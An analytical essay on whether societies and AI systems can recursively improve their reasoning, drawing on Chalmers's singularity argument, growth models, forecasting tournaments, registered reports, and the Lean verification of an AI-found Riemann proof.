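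But these agents would be learning what works for agents, which may not work for people. Engelbart's team could trust its own experience because it was a group of people trying to help other people work together. A shared archive that suits ten thousand copies of one model might be useless to a rescue crew with wet hands and no time to read. Some tests also can't be sped up. An AI system could redesign the flood agency's procedures every night, but it would have to wait for a flood, or rely on a simulation, to learn which version was best.

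Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, has proposed tools for people instead. One would add context to misleading content anywhere online, another would flag sentences that are persuasive but misleading, and a third would show how reliable a speaker's past statements on a topic have been. These are B-level tools for public debate. The C-level task would be to find out whether people who use them end up with more accurate beliefs, and to improve how designers choose and test such tools.

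An AI system could do much of that too. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people won't always be able to leave the whole problem to future AI, because rapid progress would force them to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Some of those decisions could come before anyone has an AI system good enough to help. People would also need some way to judge the system's advice. If AI systems redesign the flood agency's procedures, and then the way it evaluates procedures, the staff may find that their boats arrive sooner without knowing why. Engelbart wanted people in their position to find the next fault themselves, and they could then no longer do that.

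## Would each improvement make the next one easier?

Engelbart's arithmetic gave a large result only when work on methods succeeded year after year. Whether that can happen depends on the returns to improvement, meaning how much easier or harder each gain in reasoning ability makes the next. If each gain makes the next easier, a society that begins to improve its thinking could improve faster and faster without anyone working harder. If it makes the next harder, the society may need more and more effort just to keep improving at the same rate. Chalmers gave the most careful argument that gains could make further gains easier, but his argument was about machines.

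### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers labels the three levels in his argument "AI" (human level), "AI+" (above any human) and "AI++" (as far above us as we are above a mouse). He expects the step from AI to AI+ to be fairly easy, because engineers can usually improve a method that has just worked. If a learning algorithm produces human-level AI, a better algorithm or more training should produce something more intelligent. Some methods would not extend like this. Emulating a human brain more accurately, for example, would only produce a more accurate copy of that brain.

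The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on repeated improvement. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, which may be a human. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by some amount δ. Chalmers argues that AI₁ can create an AI₂ that exceeds it by at least δ, that AI₂ can create an AI₃, and so on. Suppose each machine is 10% more intelligent than its creator, and AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence. Then the forty-ninth machine is an AI++, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. The conclusion would hold even if the process stopped soon after that.

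All of this depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, a machine 10% more intelligent than its creator must be able to design a system at least 10% more intelligent than any its creator could have designed.

Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing people. The difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is small compared with the difference between either of them and a mouse, but Turing could design a computer and the average person could not. This suggests that small differences in ability can have large effects. But Turing and the average person face the same design problem, while each machine in the sequence faces a new one, which may be harder than the last.

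### When shrinking gains reach a limit

In *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012), the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of increases will reach a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the one before. Chalmers had already given an example, in which a 10% gain leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Even compounded, these gains never take the machines more than about 21% beyond their starting point.

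Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition. A machine counts as the next in the sequence only if it exceeds its creator by at least δ, so the gains cannot shrink below δ. This answers the objection as McDermott stated it, but the definition does not guarantee that anyone can build the next machine. The argument therefore depends on the premise that each machine in the sequence will create another, and that premise depends on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers accepted this and thought the prospects for a singularity might depend largely on the thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 papers in the symposium had focused on it.

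Total improvement can also grow without limit while each gain is smaller than the last, if the gains shrink slowly enough. Suppose the first improvement adds 1 unit, the second adds a half, the third a third, and so on. The total eventually passes any number, although it takes more than 12,000 improvements to reach 10. So McDermott's objection applies only if the gains shrink quickly, and we need evidence to find out whether they do.

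A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks offered a parallel closer to the case of a society. The teacher described a "superteacher", trained to teach better than any existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubted it, because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the pupils' brains limit what they can learn. A society that tried to improve its thinking through education alone would run into the same limits. It would have a better chance if it also improved its tools and rules, which no one person has to learn in full.

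### Why Heylighen exempts open systems

Heylighen gave a general reason to expect a closed system to level off. If we start with 100 and keep taking square roots, we get 10, 3.16, 1.78, 1.33 and so on. The numbers approach 1, which is called a fixed point because the square root of 1 is 1.

His more practical example is a program that makes other programs faster. A programmer runs it on its own code, and it becomes twice as fast. The second run has less left to fix and speeds it up by a factor of only 1.3, and the third by 1.1. The program is then 2.86 times as fast as at the start, and further rounds will add little. Yudkowsky's compiler, which gained nothing after its first round, illustrated the same problem.

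These examples show that repeated self-improvement can level off, but not that it must. Squaring also leaves 1 unchanged, but repeatedly squaring 100 gives 10,000 and then 100 million. The optimiser levels off because it becomes faster without learning new ways to optimise. If each round also produced new techniques, the gains might not shrink. So we can't judge the proportionality thesis without knowing what kind of improvement each round brings.

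Heylighen thought an open system such as a society could avoid running out of contradictions to fix, because it keeps taking in new information. Doctors who only reread their own guidelines will eventually find no more contradictions in them. If they also follow what happens to their patients, they can keep finding places where the guidelines are wrong.

That is a good reason to want an open system, but it favours societies over machines less than Heylighen hoped, because an AI that can run experiments is open too. New information also doesn't improve the methods people use to interpret it. The hospital could receive a million patient records a year and analyse them all with the same faulty statistics. Its guidelines would keep changing, but its way of revising them would stay at a fixed point.

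An experiment on AI training offers some indirect evidence. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models using different combinations of publicly known designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that six years of better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while six years of better designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Material from outside the model seems to have mattered more than redesigning the model. But much of the improvement in data came from better methods for extracting and filtering text. The result therefore fits Heylighen's view that a system needs good input, and also shows how much that input depends on the methods used to choose it.

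### A model of the returns

Ord's growth equation, dA/dt = kAʳ, can express both possibilities. Here A stands for the quality of a society's methods of reaching conclusions, and r measures the returns to improving them.

Suppose A has just doubled. The society now improves 2ʳ times as fast, but it also has twice as far to go before A doubles again. The next doubling therefore takes 2/2ʳ, or 2¹⁻ʳ, times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes ten years, we get:

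| r | Each doubling takes | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long as the last | 112 years | 748 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 50 years | 100 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 28 years | 33 years |

When r is 1.5, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the total time approaches about 34 years, at which point A would become infinite. When r is 1 or less, the doublings never get shorter, so A would never become infinite.

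In the top row, where r is 0.5, improvement never reaches a limit, unlike in McDermott's case. A society in that position would keep getting better at thinking, but each generation would see a smaller relative improvement in its lifetime than the one before.

It is hard to say what "twice as good" would mean for a society's methods. Ord shows why the choice of measure matters using mean time between failures, the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the share of mistakes falls to zero, this measure becomes infinite, even though the system has only become perfect at one kind of task. A court system that stopped convicting innocent people would have an infinite score even if it still took ten years to hear a case. The choice of scale can also change whether growth looks steady or explosive. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo rating, the usual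 measure of playing strength, but exponentially in their odds of beating a given opponent.

### Would culture be enough?

Hanson thought Chalmers did not need an argument about machines designing machines. He expected existing trends to produce superintelligence within a few centuries, if we count what a whole civilization can do with its culture and tools.

Chalmers answered that culture grows too slowly. IQ scores have risen by about three points per decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years. That might produce people more intelligent than anyone alive now, which could amount to AI+, but they would fall far short of AI++. He said Hanson had given no argument for the enormous speed-up that AI++ would require.

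Hanson used past changes in the speed of growth to estimate how fast the economy could grow after another such change. The human population doubled about every 100,000 years when people foraged and about every thousand years when they farmed. The industrial economy has doubled about every 15 years. Another speedup of that size would make the economy double every few months.

This is a real argument, but it relies on only two earlier transitions. In the model, growth within each era had an r of about 1, with a steady doubling time, and k jumped when a new era began. We can't tell from that pattern when k will jump again, or whether it will. Also, Hanson's figures measure population and output, and an economy can double in size while its courts, newspapers and laboratories get no better at finding their own mistakes.

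### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists who study innovation break r into parts. Ord sets out a version that comes from the economist Charles Jones, in which progress depends on how many researchers there are and on what they have already discovered. Two numbers describe the obstacles:

- λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they duplicate one another's work.
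- β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

If the number of researchers stays the same, r is 1 − β, which is below 1 if there is any increase in difficulty. But if AI systems do the research, better technology can also increase the supply of researchers. In that case r is 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

The best-known attempt to measure this is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years. With λ set to 1, they estimated β at about 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the economy.

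With these values, Ord's formula gives an r of 1.8 for chips and −1.1 for the economy. Each doubling would take about 0.6 times as long as the last for chips, and more than four times as long for the economy. The result for chips implies explosive growth because chip density grew about five times as fast as the research effort behind it, even though chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. But the calculation assumes that each doubling of chip density also doubles the supply of researchers. The number of human researchers did not grow that way, and machine researchers would still have to wait for factories to build the chips.

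In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Teresa Fort and colleagues disputed the general conclusion. They followed patents by American firms over several decades and found that the number of patents per researcher had risen, which suggests that slow growth has other causes. Patents are an imperfect measure, since firms can file more of them without having better ideas. Estimates of β therefore depend heavily on what researchers count as an idea.

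Neither study measured how hard it is to find better ways of reasoning. The search may get harder if controlled experiments and double-entry bookkeeping were the easy discoveries and only small refinements are left. But a new method can also help people find others, as statistics did when it let researchers compare experimental designs. Measured values of β range from 0.2 to 3.1 for technology alone, so the value for a society's methods of reasoning is uncertain.

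### What AI research adds

AI algorithms are a closer comparison because they are themselves methods of learning, and researchers can measure how much the algorithms have improved. The usual measure is efficiency, or how much less computing a new algorithm needs to reach the same result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency was rising about sixfold a year. Epoch AI, a research group that uses the same approach, first puts models on a common scale of capability. It then estimates how much of the improvement came from extra computing and attributes the rest to better software.

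In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a chart of how well the company's models predict text after their first stage of training. Their errors have fallen over time. More computing could explain some of that, but Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that people often overestimate how much computing its models need, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. If computing contributed less than people assume, better methods would account for more of the progress.

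Rapid progress doesn't necessarily mean high returns, because the companies have also put far more into research. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common test that divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If both have grown steadily, this ratio equals λ/β in Ord's model, so it is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. Suppose efficiency rises sixfold each year. If inputs triple each year, the ratio is about 1.6 and progress could speed itself up. If they grow tenfold, the ratio is about 0.8 and progress would slow down.

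The efficiency figure could also overstate how much AI systems would gain from improving their own software without getting more chips. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of their measured benefit comes from the extra computing that companies bought later. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson describes a company that trains a model with three times as much computing as the year before. Its old algorithms would have needed ten times the previous year's computing to match that model, so the new ones seem 3.3 times as efficient. With only the previous year's computing, however, the new algorithms are just 2.5 times as efficient.

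Davidson guesses that the real correction is small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months. Patel and Han's results from small models suggest that it could be larger. Multiplying their gains from data and design gives about a 44-fold rise in efficiency over six years, or a little less than twofold a year, far below Ho's sixfold. Their study used different tests and only public methods, so scale may explain only part of the gap. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the figures that would show how large the correction is.

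A recent acceleration in AI progress could be read as evidence of increasing returns. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Reinforcement learning follows a first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, and it could add a lot to the model's capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149.

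So the acceleration probably came from a new method that people found, and doesn't show that AI was already speeding up its own development. It does support another part of Chalmers's argument, that designers could do more than refine one approach because they could sometimes see a very different, better one and leap to it. A society's methods may improve in the same way, with long periods of diminishing returns and then a leap.

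### How much AI speeds up its own development

By late 2026 AI was doing a large share of the work at AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code in May 2026. It also compares Claude to an employee gaining experience, who first carries out tasks that others specify, then designs an approach to a goal, and finally decides which problems are worth working on. Writing code mostly belongs to the first stage, but an AI would need to be capable of all three to design its own successor.

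Automating one part of the work has a limited effect on the whole. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated, before the latest models, that AI made engineering at a leading company about 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the human work, and researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

Outsiders can do little to check how far this has changed. The evaluation group METR had extensive access to the company when it examined the question for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. Even the researchers at both organizations who had the evidence were very uncertain how to interpret it. Society therefore has to estimate its most important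 value of r while a few companies hold the data.

### How short can a round of improvement get?

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but in practice it comes in rounds. Somebody proposes a change, others adopt it, and they see the results before the next round begins. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can go to infinity.

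If every round takes at least a day, only a finite number of rounds fit into a century. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite at the end, however large the gains. If the first round takes six months, the second three months, the third six weeks, and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into one year. Then even a small, fixed gain in each round would be enough for a singularity. When improvement happens in rounds, an r above 1 is therefore not enough for a singularity, because the length of the rounds also has to shrink towards zero.

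Ord thinks this is very unlikely. Engineers can redesign the software around an AI model in seconds, but a better way of training models takes months, and a replacement for today's chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest improvement loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out soon.

Societies also have slow rounds of improvement. The flood agency, for example, has to wait for a flood to test its procedures. If AI algorithms improved every month while the institutions that check them improved every decade, the society might become much more capable without correcting itself much faster.

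A society therefore shouldn't expect an explosion in the strict mathematical sense, but it could still improve very quickly. Ord describes a plausible course in which growth accelerates while the rounds of improvement get shorter, continues at a high but steady rate when they can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, people would see a decade of progress every year.

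A society would find it difficult to tell which course it was on. Ord shows that if some measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, its growth would keep accelerating but it would never reach infinity. Many observers who saw only those first three months would conclude that it was going to. Past data can't settle the matter, because a loop that is speeding up now could slow down later.

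### Forecasts of automated research

Forecasters disagree about when AI will take over AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved its dates several times. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of its forecasters moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

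A mid-2026 update from the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates slightly earlier. The group's original model relied on METR's measurements of coding time horizon, which is roughly the length of the longest programming task, in human working time, that AI can usually complete. Ord warns that this measure could become infinite while AI still lacks other abilities, such as creativity.

Someone who thinks intelligence is the main bottleneck in research will find early dates plausible, because every improvement in AI eases that bottleneck. The AI researcher Ege Erdil, who has generally expected automation to come later, puts more weight on computing and experiments as bottlenecks. If he is right, AI will spend much of its time waiting for computing power and experimental results. Even clear evidence of faster research at one company would show only that the loop had begun to work, not how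 returns will change once the easier improvements are gone.

People could also choose to slow the loop down. Chalmers thought this was a more likely obstacle than diminishing returns. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Companies would cross each limit only when they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and argued that self-improvement must not go ahead without human oversight. But Lorica notes that a limit on one stage of training would give companies a reason to put more effort into other stages. They could also use the pause to find better algorithms.

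### Which abilities would improve?

Even if r is well above 1 for AI research, it may not be for a society's reasoning. Chalmers distinguishes the ability that amplifies itself from the abilities people care about. Programming ability might grow explosively because better programmers can build still better programming systems. The ability to make peace would grow with it only if the two were connected. He hopes for an indirect connection, in which systems better at design could also design systems better at other things.

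Each improvement will probably help the next one most in fields like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Much recent progress in AI came from training on problems of this kind, and Ord warns that performance may level off where nobody can reliably rate the results. A parliament, for example, has no such check on whether its new committee system leads to wiser laws, and a faster AI cannot learn to improve that system until someone can tell it which laws were wise.

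## Have human institutions improved their own reasoning?

Some institutions have changed how they reach conclusions and then measured the results, though parliaments seldom learn whether a new procedure led to wiser laws. Forecasters can wait to see whether an event occurs, and mathematicians can check a proof with software. In each case, it matters who found the fault, who changed the rule, and whether the institution reasoned better or only did more reasoning.

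### Can anyone measure how well a group thinks?

People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, and psychologists call the statistical factor behind this pattern general intelligence. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. The researchers randomly assigned 699 people to 192 small groups, which spent up to five hours on puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming.

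Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. A 2014 follow-up, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, found that a single factor explained 43% of the variation in their performance, compared with the usual 30–50% for individuals. The factor, called *c*, was related to how well members read other people's feelings and how evenly they shared the talking, and only weakly to their average or highest intelligence. The follow-up also found that skill at reading others predicted group performance as well online as in person, which is encouraging for a society whose members mostly never meet.

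Christoph Riedl, Young Ji Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a collective intelligence factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill did. If that is right, a society could improve its collective intelligence by changing its procedures, which is much easier than changing its members' brains.

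Critics doubt how much *c* predicts. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined data on 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between a group's *c* and its performance on separate tasks, with a plausible range from 0.10 to 0.40. That accounts for only about 7% of the differences in performance between groups. The studies of 491 of those groups had not controlled for members' intelligence, so clever members could explain part of the link. Individual IQ predicted performance even less well, with a correlation of 0.06, but *High-performing teams* points out that this figure comes from just five samples. Rowe and colleagues thought it was too early to say which kind of intelligence matters more.

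*High-performing teams* also describes a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, who found a single factor only for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles. Tasks involving planning, creativity or conflicting motives needed several factors. Most of a society's hard questions are of the second kind, so a single score is unlikely to measure how well a society thinks.

Another problem with using *c* here is that it ranks groups against one another. A high score doesn't even show that a group beats its own best member, and *Collective intelligence in teams* treats whether groups do as a separate line of research, called "synergy". To find out whether a group has improved, someone has to change its method and compare the results with how it would have done without the change.

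### Keeping score of forecasts

Forecasting tournaments are a good way to make that comparison. The US intelligence agencies came under pressure to examine their methods after they wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency that serves them, began a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events.

The organizers scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who said 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36. Over many questions, forecasters do best by stating the probabilities they believe, so the rule discourages vague or boastful forecasts.

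Barbara Mellers, Lyle Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe how their group won the first two years of the tournament. They randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, and to average several estimates when available. Both training and teamwork made forecasts more accurate. The group also put the top 2% of first-year forecasters into elite teams, which did better still.

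Welton Chang, Eva Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' accuracy by 6–11% in a four-year series of tournaments. Here the reasoning itself improved, and random assignment makes it unlikely that better forecasters had chosen to be trained. The gain was modest, though good for so little training. It looks like a single success of the kind Engelbart calculated would be insufficient, rather than a gain that compounds.

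It is also less clear that the agencies improved. They funded the research into what works, but the people who got better were volunteers. An analyst whose boss wants a confident story may have little use for a well-calibrated forecast of 60%. Tournaments also need questions that can be clearly answered within a reasonable time, which excludes most questions about whether a policy was wise.

### Accepting a study before anyone knows the result

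Scientists have a similar problem with incentives. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, so researchers have a reason to try one analysis after another until something looks significant. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large network of researchers, published its attempt to repeat 100 psychology studies. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repetitions.

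Some psychologists and neuroscientists had already begun to change the rules for publishing studies. In 2013 the journal *Cortex*, at the urging of the neuroscientist Chris Chambers, introduced registered reports. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data, so reviewers can ask for a larger sample or a better test while there is still time to make the change. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow it.

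*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Psychologists are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. But researchers chose which format to use, and they may pick a registered report when they doubt the hypothesis, so the gap may overstate the effect of the format by an unknown amount.

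Courtney Soderberg, Timothy Errington and colleagues (2021) had 353 researchers rate registered reports and comparable papers. On a scale from −4 to +4, the registered reports came out about one point ahead on the rigour of their methods and analysis. There was no clear difference in novelty, so fewer positive results did not clearly mean duller research. I count registered reports as an improvement in reasoning, and reformers inside the field introduced them without any central authority.

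A prominent attempt to show that such reforms work then failed to meet its own standard. In November 2023, John Protzko, Jon Krosnick and colleagues published *High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories discovered 16 new effects using large samples, preregistration (a public plan written in advance) and open materials, then repeated one another's studies. The paper reported that the effects were on average almost as large in the repeat studies, and credited these methods for the result.

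Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer compared the paper with its preregistration and found that the plan did not contain the analysis behind the headline claim, although the paper stated that it did. The project's original aim was to study whether effects shrink as researchers repeat the studies. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The laboratories' 16 effects may still be real, but the paper also had no comparison group of laboratories using the old methods, so it could not have shown that the reforms were responsible.

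The reformers had made the mistake they were warning others about. Two outsiders caught it because the reforms had produced a written plan that they could compare with the paper. They would have had much less to check in an ordinary study.

### Letting an AI draft the common ground

Registered reports help a group that already agrees on what evidence would settle a question, but citizens arguing about politics often don't agree on that. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI drafted several statements that might represent the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the most widely acceptable ones. Members criticized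 the winning draft, and the AI revised it.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated the AI's as clearer and less biased. Many changed their views afterwards, and groups moved closer to agreement. The successful statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms as well as the majority's position. A virtual citizens' assembly chosen to represent the British population produced similar results.

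This is better evidence of agreement than of good reasoning, because the AI learned to write statements that people would endorse, and people can endorse a mistake. A fairer test would measure whether mediated groups are right more often on questions whose answers become known later, like those in the forecasting tournaments.

People may also not want to take part. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 Germans. Some read about deliberation run with AI, and others read about the same tasks done by people. Those who read about AI were less willing to join and expected a worse discussion. They had only read a description, so experience might change their minds. But if people who distrust AI stayed away, their views would be missing from any common ground the others found.

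### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians have gone furthest in changing how they decide what is true. Expert referees usually read a proof and look for mistakes. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal balls, which relied on long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not check everything. To get around this limit, Hales organized a project to write out the entire proof in a form that a computer could verify, and the team finished in 2014.

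Lean works on the same principle. It breaks a proof into steps so small that a fairly short program, the kernel, can check each one against fixed rules of logic. These rules are the same whatever the proof is about, and anyone who distrusts the kernel can write another. The kernel would reject a sign error like the one in OpenAI's manuscripts.

A proof can pass Lean's kernel without establishing what its author announced. The author might have defined a term wrongly and proved a different theorem. Lean also lets users add axioms, which it accepts without proof, so someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. On 12 November 2026, the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, published four criteria for judging such announcements. Alpöge released the Riemann proof eight days later, so mathematicians had set their standard before they saw the result, much as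 in a registered report.

A joint statement the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof met all four:

- The statement is correct. It comes from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same raw proof.
- The code proves that statement. Volunteers put Mathlib's version in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
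- The proof is valid. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it, and two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records many of these checks as they finished. All 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors, and its main theorems relied on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI had found the proof. The verdict did not rest on the tool's judgment, because others ran the checkers themselves and got the same answer.

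*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) contrasts this with the months that usually follow the announcement of a significant proof. No referee could have read 17 million lines. The community now reasons about correctness faster and more reliably, and hundreds of people contributed by building the library, writing the checkers and agreeing on the criteria.

People could not learn much from reading the original proof. Alpöge released no ordinary paper, and said at first that one would have run to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. Alpöge also guessed that most of the proof was unnecessary. A 76,000-line version, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, followed on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's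 checks. Shortening a proof makes it easier to study, but people still have to find the ideas in it and explain them.

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, which its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes as "the most classical and compelling" of its challenges. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute is withholding the prize for now because its rules require not only that the proof be correct but also that mathematicians understand and broadly accept it.

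De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must by definition be intelligible and give people insight. They concede that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, and depend on what the community already understands. So by their own account, the old standard was weaker on correctness. Their definition doesn't change whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and mathematicians can now safely rely on the hypothesis. Their stronger point is that a new idea in a proof often helps with other problems, and a community that knows only that a theorem is true has to leave that benefit to the AI that found the proof.

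### Too many papers to read

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, so human reviewers have to decide what deserves attention. AI has made their work much harder. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) adds that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

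The problem first affected arXiv's volunteer moderators. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many poor papers, which could delay good papers by days or weeks. arXiv had already tightened its rules several times in a year. It had stopped taking review and position papers in computer science, required new authors to be endorsed by an existing one, and announced one-year bans for people who submitted AI slop. On 1 October 2026 it limited everyone to two submissions a month.

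Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, after the cap took effect, about 4% more than in September. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can get around it by taking turns, as telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to do. Because the rule was meant to share out moderators' time, whether good papers now wait less would be a better test of it than the total number of submissions.

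Avasthi (2026) objects to basing the cap on how much arXiv's volunteer moderators can read. AI removed a natural limit on how fast people could write papers, and arXiv replaced it with one that restricts how much science enters the record. Even rejected papers count toward an author's allowance. This is a fair description, and Boboris calls the cap a stopgap that gives arXiv time to improve moderation. So far, arXiv has protected its old way of judging papers but hasn't found a better one.

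STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, tried to change what it judges. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them or why they matter. It adds that such authors could not answer questions at a conference, and that too many of their papers would leave no time for proper discussion. The 99-member programme committee debated and voted for several changes, which the steering committee approved. Authors may submit at most five papers, under their own names, and the organizers publish every submission. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

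Each paper also needs a 20–30 minute video in which a human author explains the main ideas. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The video directly tests the author's understanding, which a proof checker does not. It can also mislead reviewers, because a shy author may understand a result better than the video suggests, and a fluent one can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote.

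The STOC committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, after about 800 in each of the two previous years, but the public list has 1,665. Submissions also rose despite limits at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It allowed 20 papers per author, and only one from newcomers, but received 60,000, three times as many as the year before. Nobody knows how many papers the conferences would have received without limits, so the limits may have reduced the number.

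With their new rules, the institutions even added to one another's burden. STOC required authors to submit every paper to arXiv before the conference's 2 November deadline. arXiv's total was 1,789 higher in October than in September, and STOC's 1,665 papers may account for part of the increase, although many of them would have gone to arXiv anyway. Each institution had a sensible reason for its rule, but an author with five STOC papers now needed co-authors to submit some of them because of arXiv's monthly cap.

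So far, output has grown and there is no evidence that reviewing has improved. STOC is treating its rules as experiments and plans to keep the ones that work. It will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027 and hold the conference in June, when the audience can ask authors questions and see who can answer. But the committee made all its changes at once and kept no group of papers under the old rules, so even if the talks are good, it will struggle to tell whether the videos helped.

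## Do societies of AI agents reason better than their members?

Unlike the STOC committee, researchers who study AI agents can run thousands of groups, change one rule and run them again. These groups are the closest available test of a fast, networked collective because their members work at machine speed, read one another's output almost instantly and leave a record of every message.

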